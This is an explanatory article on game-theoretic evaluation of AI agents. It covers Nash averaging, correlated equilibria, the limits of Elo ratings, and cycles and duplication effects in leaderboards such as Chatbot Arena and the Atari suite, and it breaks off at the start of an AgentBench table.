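# Game-theoretic evaluation of AI agents: scoring agents and tasks as strategies in a normal-form game

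## What does it mean to treat an evaluation as a normal-form game?

Game-theoretic evaluation is a family of methods that use game theory to score AI agents and the tasks that test them. Most leaderboards take ordinary results, such as win rates between chess programs or the marks of several language models on several tests, and condense them into an average or an Elo rating. Elo gives each agent one number, and the difference between two agents' numbers predicts who wins. A game-theoretic evaluator instead treats these results as the payoff table of a game, finds an equilibrium of that game, and uses it to set how much each opponent or task counts in a score. Researchers have used the approach on trading programs, Go engines, football teams, Atari-playing agents and language models.

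The reason to treat an evaluation as a game is that an agent's results depend on the opponents and tasks it faces. A poker program that beats weak opponents by a wide margin may lose to strong ones, and a model that codes well may negotiate badly. In their survey of the field, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) point out that any score for a single strategy assumes something about what everyone else plays. A plain average assumes that all opponents are equally likely, while an equilibrium assumes that the other players choose sensibly.

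### Players, strategies and payoffs

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player's payoff for every combination of strategies. All players choose once, at the same time. Here $a_p$ is the strategy of player $p$, $a_{-p}$ is the strategies of everyone else, $a$ is the whole combination, and $G_p(a)$ is the payoff to $p$. With two players, the rule fits into a table. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has three strategies, and the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

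A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy $\sigma_p$ is a probability distribution over the player's strategies, and its payoff is an expected value:

$$G_p(\sigma_p,\sigma_{-p})=\sum_a \sigma_p(a_p)\,\sigma_{-p}(a_{-p})\,G_p(a)$$

Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors earns −1/4. Paper is the best response, meaning the strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing:

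$$BR_p(\sigma_{-p})=\arg\max_{\sigma_p} G_p(\sigma_p,\sigma_{-p})$$

The deviation gain measures how much a player would win or lose by switching. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, define it for any joint distribution $\sigma$ over combinations of strategies. For player $p$ switching to a fixed strategy $a'_p$ it is

$$\delta_p^{\sigma}(a'_p)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big(G_p(a'_p,a_{-p})-G_p(a)\big)$$

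If both players use the rock-heavy mixture above, each earns 0 on average. The deviation gain is 1/4 for switching to paper and −1/4 for switching to scissors. Many authors call a player's largest deviation gain regret, which is 1/4 here.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent mixed strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, $\delta_p^{\sigma}(a'_p)\le 0$ for every player $p$ and every $a'_p$, and the joint distribution is a product, $\sigma(a)=\prod_p \sigma_p(a_p)$. The rock-heavy mixture fails this test because a player gains by switching to paper. Playing each move a third of the time passes, because every move then earns 0 on average. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

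The word "independent" excludes something that people do all the time, which is to coordinate on a signal. Take two friends who want to go to a concert together. If both go to hear Bach, their payoffs are 3 and 2; if both go to hear Stravinsky, 2 and 3; if they miss each other, both get 0. Now let a device toss a coin and privately send both to Bach or both to Stravinsky. Whoever hears "Bach" knows that the other heard it too, and disobeying would bring 0. Each friend averages 2.5. Without the device, the only Nash equilibrium that treats the two alike has each going to the preferred concert with probability 3/5, and they miss each other so often that each averages 1.2. (The survey prints 2/3 in place of 3/5, which is the answer for payoffs of 2 and 1.)

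The coin toss is a correlated equilibrium (CE). Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, describe the mechanism: a device draws a combination from a publicly known distribution and secretly recommends to each player its own part. The distribution is a CE if no player, having heard the recommendation $a''_p$, gains by playing some other $a'_p$:

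$$\sum_{a_{-p}} \sigma(a''_p,a_{-p})\,\big(G_p(a'_p,a_{-p})-G_p(a''_p,a_{-p})\big)\le 0$$

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker condition than a CE. Each player must decide before the draw whether to follow the device or commit to one fixed strategy, so the condition is $\delta_p^{\sigma}(a'_p)\le 0$, without the requirement that $\sigma$ be a product. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the device draws one of the six untied pairs of moves, each with probability 1/6. A player who commits in advance to any one move, such as scissors, gains nothing, because the opponent is equally likely to show any of the three moves. But a player who first hears "rock" learns that the opponent holds paper or scissors. Switching to scissors would then earn 1/2 on average, while rock would earn 0, so the distribution is a CCE but not a CE.

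Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. The sets of CEs and CCEs are also easier to work with because their conditions are linear in $\sigma$, so they can be searched with linear programming. The product requirement makes the Nash conditions nonlinear in general.

### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

One player's payoffs do not determine what kind of game it is playing. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) illustrate this by combining one set of payoffs for the row player with three different sets for the column player. The tables below show their payoffs multiplied by ten, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

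Opposed interests:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 7 | 10, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 10 | 7, 3 |

Shared interests:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

Mixed interests:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 4 | 10, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 10 | 7, 6 |

In every table, the row player does better with a than with b, whatever the column player does. With opposed interests, the column player responds with c, and the row player gets 3. With shared interests, the column player responds with d, and both get 10. The mixed table has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is (a, c), which gives the row player 3 and the column player 4. Both would get more at (b, d), but from there the row player can gain 3 by switching to a, and the column player can gain 4 by switching to c.

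The two payoffs in each cell of the opposed table add up to 10. Subtracting 5 from every payoff makes it a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss, without changing what either side would choose. The other two tables are general-sum games, a class that covers every pattern of interests.

### The agent as a strategy

When a program plays poker, the program is the player and its ways of betting are the strategies. An evaluation usually treats the whole program as a single strategy, and the player is an imagined chooser who decides which program to enter in the match. The game of choosing programs is the meta-game, and the poker match is the base game. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) describes meta-games as simplified versions of intractably large games, in which the analyst considers a short list of complete procedures rather than every possible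 way to play.

For example, Marris, Lanctot and colleagues model a season of England's Premier League as a two-player game in which each player picks one of the league's 20 teams to field. The teams are the strategies, so a mixed strategy is a lottery over teams. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of lotteries, one for each player, where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

An equilibrium of the meta-game therefore describes choices among the agents in the table. It does not imply that any agent plays the base game well. If every poker program in the table is poor, the meta-game still has an equilibrium, but that equilibrium consists only of poor programs.

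This approach is about twenty-five years old and comes from computer science influenced by economics. Wellman and colleagues trace it to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis. Walsh used simulation to estimate what various bidding rules would earn in an auction that forms supply chains, then looked for approximate Nash equilibria among those rules. In 2002, Walsh and a group at IBM published the first paper to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation, studying pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rules of thumb. Wellman named the approach in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006).

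In one example from the survey, three bidders compete for three goods in a series of auctions. Each bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of the goods already won. Since the bidders are interchangeable, there are only ten distinct combinations of strategies, and thousands of simulations provide the average payoffs. If all three bid low, at 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who alone switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. Nobody gains by switching, so bidding low is an equilibrium of this game. It may not be an equilibrium of the real auction, because a bidder there could use rules other than these three.

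Researchers moved from analysing auctions to evaluating agents when the Trading Agent Competition, a yearly contest from 2000 onwards, produced dozens of trading programs by different teams. They began to treat the programs themselves as the strategies. In 2018 *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* extended Walsh's payoff tables to games in which the two sides have different strategies, and applied them to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) covered evaluating agents on tasks as well as against opponents.

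### What fills the table

Evaluators build these games in three ways, and the same vocabulary means different things in each.

When an evaluation pits **agents against agents**, every agent plays every other, and the results fill the table. Balduzzi and colleagues convert the probability $p_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ into log-odds, $\log\big(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\big)$. A 90% chance of winning becomes 2.2 and the opponent's 10% chance becomes −2.2, so the meta-game is zero-sum. If the agents negotiate instead, each cell holds two payoffs that need not sum to zero, and the players choosing the agents have interests that partly conflict and partly align, as the negotiators do. When results vary between runs, the evaluator averages over many runs. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), for instance, estimates each cell by simulating the base game repeatedly from different starting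 states.

A full table also has cells that a tournament leaves empty, where an agent plays against copies of itself. These cells can matter a good deal. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) found that all the trading programs in their 2005 sample did badly among copies of themselves, probably because the copies competed for the same niche. The tournament never tested this, so the designers had little reason to care about it.

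**Agents against tasks.** Here the evaluator has a table of scores and no contest at all. Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, have taken a coding test and a negotiation test, with scores from 0 to 1:

| | Coding | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Y** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Z** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The evaluator turns this into a game with two players. One picks an agent and receives its score, and the other picks a task and receives the negative of that score. If they pick X and negotiation, their payoffs are 0.2 and −0.2. Balduzzi and colleagues did this with 20 agents and 54 Atari games, after rescaling the scores because points are not comparable between games. They also give a symmetric version, in which each player picks both agents and tasks. A player's payoff is then the score of its own agents on the rival's tasks, minus the score of the rival's agents on its own tasks.

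The evaluator chooses to make this game adversarial. Only one of two chess programs can win, but nobody gains when a model fails a coding test. The score table records only the agent's payoff, which is equally compatible with a contest and a partnership, as the three small tables above show. Giving both choosers the agent's score would shift weight towards the tasks on which agents do best, whereas making the task chooser an adversary shifts it towards the tasks that expose the available agents' weaknesses. The adversarial setup is defensible for an examiner, although Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that Nash "is a harsh master".

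The same construction works with more players. Marris and colleagues summarize the general method as "sets as players, elements as strategies". They argue that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two language models' answers to the same prompt, is most naturally a three-player game in which two players each pick a model and the third picks a prompt.

**A matrix game as the task.** An evaluator can also give the agent a payoff table and ask for a move. For example, a language model might see the mixed-interest table above, with an explanation of the payoffs, and have to choose a or b. Here the agent is the player, and the game is the base game. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys work of this kind, in which each model is a player with its own strategies and payoffs. Its examples include GTBench, a set of ten classic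 board, card, negotiation and auction games. In this setting, the evaluator uses an equilibrium as a standard to compare the model's moves against, not to weight opponents or tasks.

An evaluator can also build a meta-game on top of a matrix game, by letting several agents play the matrix game against one another and entering their average payoffs in the meta-game. Suppose one agent always plays a, another always plays b, and a third chooses between them by tossing a coin. Against an opponent that always plays c in the mixed-interest table, they earn 3, 0 and 1.5 on average. The meta-game has three strategies, one for each agent, even though the row player has only two moves in the matrix game.

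### From an equilibrium to a score

An equilibrium is a distribution, and a leaderboard needs a number for each agent. The payoff rating is the expected payoff of a strategy when the others play their part of the equilibrium:

$$r_p(a_p)=\sum_{a_{-p}} G_p(a_p,a_{-p})\,\sigma(a_{-p}\mid a_p)$$

A strategy's mass rating is its probability $\sigma(a_p)$ at the equilibrium. Its regret score is the deviation gain $\delta_p^{\sigma}(a_p)$, which is 0 or less at an equilibrium. In the opposed-interest table, the equilibrium is (a, c). Strategy a therefore has a payoff rating of 3, a mass of 1 and a deviation gain of 0, while b has a payoff rating of 0, a mass of 0 and a deviation gain of −3.

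At a Nash equilibrium, the payoff rating and the deviation gain rank a player's strategies in the same order because they differ only by that player's equilibrium payoff. Nash averaging, the best-known method for zero-sum games, is a payoff rating. Deviation ratings use the deviation gain under a CCE. With correlated play, the payoff rating conditions on the strategy being recommended, so a strategy that the device never recommends has no rating unless the evaluator adds a rule for it.

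Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman were early users of regret as a score, and their results show how much the kind of score matters. In the supply chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, six programs run rival computer manufacturers for a simulated year and compete for the most profit. They found an equilibrium among the 2006 programs, a mixture of three with probabilities 0.558, 0.254 and 0.188. They then asked how much a manufacturer would gain by switching from this mixture to each of eleven programs from 2005 and 2006. The three programs in the mixture tie at a gain of 0, as they must in an equilibrium, but if they were scored by their probability in the mixture, one would score higher than the other two combined.

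TacTex, which had won the 2005 tournament with an average profit of $4.74 million in the final, came last of the eleven, with a loss of $5.96 million. Mertacor, which had finished third in that final with $0.55 million, came fourth and was the best of the 2005 entries. This reversal does not show that the wrong program won in 2005, because the equilibrium consisted of programs from 2006, the simulations used the 2006 rules, and Jordan and colleagues had to use versions of the programs that could not learn from one game to the next, as TacTex had done in the tournament.

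## Why can average scores and Elo ratings mislead?

If agents $i$ and $j$ have Elo ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by the gap between the actual and predicted results, multiplied by a constant that is usually 16 or 32. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected win does. Chatbot Arena now fits its ratings to all the votes at once, using a statistical model called Bradley–Terry, but the prediction formula is the same.

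The Elo formula assumes that a single number can describe an agent's skill. The predicted odds depend only on the difference between two ratings, so they multiply along any chain of opponents. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the predicted odds of A beating C are 6 to 1, even if the two have never met. This lets a leaderboard rank agents that have few opponents in common, but it works only if the real odds also multiply this way.

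Average scores and Elo ratings can mislead when agents beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each move beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three have the same record and get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance for every pairing, although the result of every pairing is certain. More matches would not correct the prediction. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo converges to ratings at which each agent's predicted win rates have the same total as its observed win rates. Many different tables of results share the same totals, so they produce the same ratings.

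### Transitive and cyclic parts

Any complete table of win rates splits into a part that Elo can represent and a part that it cannot. Let $A_{ij}$ be the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$, and let $r_i$ now be the average of $i$'s log-odds against all $n$ agents, counting 0 against itself. Then

$$A_{ij}=\underbrace{(r_i-r_j)}_{\text{transitive}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\big(A_{ij}+A_{jk}+A_{ki}\big)}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

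Each term in the sum goes round a triangle, from $i$ to $j$ to $k$ and back to $i$. If a single number captures each agent's skill, the three steps sum to zero. Elo can reproduce a table exactly only when this holds for every triangle. The Hodge decomposition splits a table into a part that ratings can reproduce and a cyclic part. Suppose that in a noisy rock-paper-scissors the stronger move wins 90% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.2. The three steps then add up to 6.6, every rating is 0, and the cyclic part accounts for the whole table. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses the decomposition to model the two parts separately.

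A table of win rates can have a cyclic part without containing an actual cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the order is clearly A, B, C. But Elo assumes that odds multiply, so the first two results would imply that A beats C 69% of the time. Elo therefore ranks the three agents correctly but gets some of the odds wrong.

Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo keeps an approximation of the cyclic part. In its simplest form each agent has a rating and two further numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the predicted log-odds are

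$$r_i-r_j+x_iy_j-y_ix_j$$

The two extra numbers place each agent at a point on a plane. The added term raises $i$'s predicted chance of beating $j$ when $j$ lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $i$, so three agents spaced evenly around a circle each beat the next, as in rock-paper-scissors.

One test compared seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program called Zen. Three of these programs form a cycle: Zen, an AlphaGo that uses a network to judge positions (the value version), and another that uses a network to propose moves (the policy version).

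| Probability that | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| the value version beats the policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| the policy version beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen beats the value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Over all eight programs, the overall error (the square root of the summed squared errors) falls from 0.85 with Elo to 0.35 with the multidimensional version. Some of that improvement is expected, since the multidimensional version has three numbers per program instead of one and there are only 28 pairings to fit.

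### Are there cycles among language models?

Some cycles do appear in comparisons of AI models, though most of the known ones are weak. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined seven sets of pairwise preferences covering text, images, video and search, and found cycles in four. In Chatbot Arena's votes on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a set on image generation, the win rates in the cycle are 52%, 52% and 51%, which could easily be chance. Each of the seven sets also has one model that beats all the others, so the cycles only affect the ranking below it.

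Noise is an even bigger problem in small samples, where it can easily produce cycles by chance. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) drew 3,600 small tables, each covering seven systems and five questions, from the verdicts of ten language-model judges, and found cycles in some of the tables. But three equally good systems form a cycle a quarter of the time if every comparison is a coin toss. Cycles may also come from the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had a language model compare three models' answers to the same instruction, and found inconsistent verdicts both when the models were close in strength and when they were far apart.

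With far more data, the cycles nearly vanish. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. Rating methods that allow for cycles reduced the prediction error on held-out votes by about 0.02% at most, and did worse than plain ratings on pairs of models they had not been fitted to. The researchers also found that votes between closely related models are more lopsided than the ratings imply, which breaches the single-line assumption in a different way. Llama 3 70B, for example, beats Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. This matters to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one, but it hardly affects the leaderboard, where correcting for it moves no model by more than 8 points.

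Elo can also predict well when the Bradley–Terry model it assumes is false. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested that model on eight data sets, including chess, tennis, StarCraft and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. Elo still predicted the next result better than a multidimensional Elo on five of them. They attribute Elo's advantage largely to sparse data. A method with more numbers per player needs more games to learn them, and most players in these data sets have met only a small fraction of the others. The multidimensional version predicts better in Hearthstone, where 27 players average more than 4,600 games each.

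Sparse data is a weaker explanation for Chatbot Arena, where models average about 23,000 votes each. Elo still has a slightly lower loss there, 0.6607 against 0.6611, and even the most flexible method, which keeps a separate win rate for every pair, has a loss of 0.6619. The more likely reason is that the votes are close to transitive, as Bakshi and colleagues' results also suggest. Elo is a sensible choice for such data because it needs only one number per model and one small update per vote.

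### Counting the same thing several times

Averages also have a problem unrelated to cycles. In the earlier score table, agent X scores 0.9 on coding and 0.2 on negotiation, Y scores 0.4 and 0.8, and Z scores 0.5 on both. Suppose the test suite contains the coding task three times, perhaps under different names.

| | Average with one coding task | Average with three |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.55 | 0.725 |
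| **Y** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **Z** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Y drops from first place to a tie for last, and X takes the lead, although no agent has changed. If coding makes up a share $w$ of the tests, X averages $0.2+0.7w$ and Y averages $0.8-0.4w$, so X beats Y when $w>6/11$, or about 55%. Whoever assembles the suite can therefore decide which agent ranks first, perhaps without noticing.

Elo has the same weakness with opponents. If we add a second copy of rock to the noisy rock-paper-scissors game above and let every pair play equally often, paper has two opponents it usually beats, and scissors has two it usually loses to. The best-fitting ratings put paper 72 points above the two rocks and scissors 72 points below them. These ratings give paper a 70% chance of beating scissors, even though paper loses 90% of those matches.

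On a public leaderboard, users submit the duplicate prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked at 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena sent to models made by Cohere, where several of the researchers work. Removing exact and near duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. They did not measure how much the duplicates changed the models' scores. A question that many people ask may deserve more weight, so repetition is not necessarily an error.

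A familiar mix of prompts is also easier to train for. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. A language model then judged each version against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the version with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the one with none. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar drift over time. In their simulation, models selected for their Elo ratings specialise in whatever skill the prompts over-represent.

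### Selective entries and fragile votes

A developer can also gain by choosing which results to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before its Llama 4 release, and that the Arena did not require developers to publish every variant's score. Any measured score includes some luck, so the best of several scores is, on average, higher than a single one, even if the variants are equally good. The researchers tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places. The researchers have ties to Cohere, which competes on this leaderboard and so has an interest in the outcome, but ordinary sampling error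 is enough to produce this result.

Rankings are also fragile when the top models are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the data, changed Chatbot Arena's top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna-13b and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, and upsets like these affect a rating the most. The two leaders were evidently almost tied, so the swap is stronger evidence against reading much into first place than against the ratings as a whole.

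People can also manipulate ratings deliberately. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used an offline copy of Chatbot Arena to estimate that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could shift a model's rank if the site had no defences. The researchers did not report that anyone had carried out such an attack, and they worked with the Arena's developers to add defences.

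Game theory can correct only some of these faults. An equilibrium can discount a duplicated task or a redundant opponent because it does not have to weight every row and column of the table equally. But it cannot correct for dishonest votes or for a developer withholding 26 scores, because the table does not record either.

### When the average is the right score

If the mix of tasks in a test matches the mix in actual use, the average score is what a buyer needs. A company that expects three coding jobs for every negotiation should weight coding at 75%. X's 0.725 is then its expected score on the company's work, and X is the right agent to choose. The three coding tasks distort the ranking only if they were included by accident or if the company's work has a different mix. Likewise, a chess program that will play in a known league should have its results weighted by how often it will meet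 each rival, even if many rivals are near-copies of one another.

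## How are agents scored when the game has two players with opposed interests?

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, rates strategies in two-player zero-sum games by their payoffs. The evaluator builds the zero-sum payoff table, finds its equilibria by linear programming, picks the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly across strategies, and calculates every strategy's expected payoff against it. Marris and colleagues note that voting theory already had a special case of Nash averaging, known as maximal lotteries.

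### A worked example

In the earlier game between an agent chooser and an adversarial task chooser, X scores 0.9 on coding and 0.2 on negotiation, Y scores 0.4 and 0.8, and Z scores 0.5 on both. If the task chooser picks coding with probability $q$, the three agents can expect

$$X: 0.2+0.7q \qquad Y: 0.8-0.4q \qquad Z: 0.5$$

The agent chooser will respond with whichever agent has the highest expected score, so the task chooser needs the $q$ that makes this highest score as low as possible. X's score rises with $q$ and Y's falls, and both equal 32/55, or about 0.58, at $q=6/11$. At any other $q$, either X or Y scores more than that, so the task chooser picks coding with probability 6/11 and negotiation with probability 5/11.

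The agent chooser has the reverse problem of making its lowest expected score as high as possible. If it picks X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise, its expected score is $0.4+0.5p$ on coding and $0.8-0.6p$ on negotiation. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at $p=4/11$, where the score is again 32/55. Z gets no weight because it would score only 0.50 against the task mix.

| | Coding | Negotiation | Weight | Nash average |
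|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4/11 | 0.58 |
| **Y** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7/11 | 0.58 |
| **Z** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

X and Y tie because a player randomises only between strategies that earn the same payoff. Every agent with weight in the equilibrium therefore gets the same score, which is the highest in the table. Nash averaging cannot rank these agents against each other, even if their weights are very different.

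### Why zero-sum games are easy to solve

With more agents and tasks, a computer does the same calculation as a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. Let $S_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s score on task $j$. The agent chooser looks for weights $p_i$ that guarantee the highest possible score $v$:

$$\max_{p,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i S_{ij}\ge v \;\text{ for every task } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1,\qquad p_i\ge 0$$

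The task chooser looks for weights $q_j$ that hold every agent to the lowest possible score $w$:

$$\min_{q,\,w}\; w \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j S_{ij}q_j\le w \;\text{ for every agent } i,\qquad \sum_j q_j=1,\qquad q_j\ge 0$$

The two answers are equal, $v=w$, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. This common number is called the value of the game, and in the worked example it is 32/55.

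In a zero-sum game, each player can solve its own linear program without knowing the other's mixed strategy, because the opponent's best response is always the one that minimizes the player's payoff. In a general-sum game, the opponent's best response depends on the opponent's own payoffs, so it may differ from the worst case the player prepares for.

Zero-sum games also have no coordination problem. If such a game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and the players still get that value when they play strategies from different equilibria. By contrast, if one of the two friends choosing a concert follows the Bach equilibrium and the other follows the Stravinsky equilibrium, they go to different concerts and both get 0.

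A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, and the scores of agents that get no weight in any of them may depend on which one the evaluator uses. Nash averaging picks the equilibrium with the highest entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is largest when the weight is spread evenly. Any average of two equilibrium mixes is also an equilibrium mix, and entropy is strictly concave, so exactly one equilibrium has the highest entropy.

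Balduzzi and colleagues define the task version using a larger symmetric game, in which each player picks both agents and tasks. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, prove that this larger game gives the same answer as the simpler one used here.

### Agents against agents

When agents play each other, both players choose from the same list, and the payoff is the log-odds $A_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$. Neither player has an advantage, so the value of the game is 0. If $p^*$ is the equilibrium with the highest entropy, agent $i$'s Nash average is

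$$n_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j$$

Every agent with a positive weight gets a score of 0, and every other agent gets 0 or less. In the noisy rock-paper-scissors from the previous section, each move gets a weight of 1/3 and a score of 0.

If the log-odds are perfectly transitive, the agent with the highest rating gets all the weight (or shares it equally in a tie). Every other agent's score is its rating minus the leader's, so the ranking is the same as Elo's.

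The leader also gets all the weight whenever it beats every other agent, even if the others beat one another in a cycle. Nash averaging then ranks the remaining agents only by their results against the leader. In all seven sets of preferences that Gharat and colleagues examined, one model beats all the others, so Nash averaging would ignore every comparison between two lower-ranked models, while Elo uses them all.

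### What happens to copies

Suppose the test suite in the worked example contains the coding task three times. The task chooser can divide its 6/11 probability on coding among the copies in any way without changing any agent's expected score. The entropy rule selects the even split, 2/11 each. X and Y still score 0.58 and Z still scores 0.50, whereas the plain average changed the ranking. A second copy of X would likewise split X's 4/11 with the original.

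Adding a copy of an opponent also leaves the scores unchanged. If we add a second rock to rock-paper-scissors, the two rocks get probability 1/6 each, paper and scissors keep their 1/3, and every score stays at 0, whereas the Elo ratings became unequal.

Adding a near-copy of a task has a small effect here. Suppose X scores 0.88 on a second version of the coding test, while Y and Z score the same as before. The task chooser moves all of coding's weight to the new version, and the top score falls from 0.582 to 0.578.

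Balduzzi and colleagues state a theorem that copies never change the scores. This is true if the original game has only one equilibrium, but it can fail if there are several. Suppose that A and B draw with each other and both beat C, A with log-odds of 1 and B with log-odds of 2. Any mix of A and B is an equilibrium, and the most even one gives each half the weight, so C scores −1.5. With a second copy of B, the most even mix gives a third each to A, B and the copy, and C's score drops to −1.67. The proof shows that the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium after the copying, but not that the entropy rule still selects it. The leaders' scores don't change, because they equal the value of the game at every equilibrium, but the order of the agents below them can.

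The rule fails more seriously outside zero-sum games. Liu and colleagues show this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. The entropy rule first selects an equilibrium in which both drivers swerve with probability 11/12. After "straight" is duplicated, that equilibrium has the lowest entropy, so the rule ranks it below those in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

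### Small changes in the data

Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that if every log-odds in the table is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, no opponent can gain more than $\epsilon$ on average against the calculated mix. They call this guarantee "quite weak" because the mix can change abruptly.

In one of their examples, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C and A are almost even. If C wins slightly more than half of its matches against A, the three agents form a cycle and all score 0. If A wins slightly more than half, it beats both of the others and gets all the weight, and B's score drops from 0 to −1.5 even though B's own results have not changed. A few matches between A and C could decide which of these rankings the evaluator publishes.

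### The Atari re-analysis

Balduzzi and colleagues took their Atari scores from published results. Most of the 20 agents were variants of DQN, DeepMind's deep-learning program for Atari, and one was a human player. They rescaled the scores on each of the 54 Atari games so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. They then solved the game between agents and tasks with a linear program, without finding the equilibrium with the highest entropy.

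Five agents kept weight:

| | Weight | Nash average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.328 | 0.354 | 0.470 |
| Rainbow | 0.297 | 0.354 | 0.755 |
| PopArt | 0.206 | 0.354 | 0.457 |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 0.135 | 0.354 | 0.529 |
| Distributional DQN | 0.034 | 0.354 | 0.600 |

Five games also had nonzero weight: Double Dunk (0.318), Centipede (0.287), Private Eye (0.215), Asterix (0.133) and Montezuma's Revenge (the remaining 0.047). The human ranked eighth by plain average, far behind Rainbow, but tied for first by Nash average. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs appeared to beat humans at Atari because the suite contained too many games that suited the programs.

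The human's tie for first is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every agent with weight ties for first. To get weight, the human only had to do much better than the programs on a few games that the task chooser could use against those programs. Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge were good candidates, because the 20 agents averaged only 0.08 and 0.07 on them after rescaling. The result still shows that the programs of the time had weaknesses that weren't visible in the plain average.

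The human's first place is now a historical result. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari suite. An agent that loses to another on every task gets no weight in the equilibrium, so adding Agent57 to the table would remove a human with those baseline scores from first place.

### The objection to a hostile task chooser

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging may score agents on only a few tasks, however many the evaluator has collected. They call this adversarial task selection and found it in every data set for which they report a Nash average. One of these was AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks, such as using a database or shopping online.

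| | Candidates | Tasks | Candidates tied for first | Tasks with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
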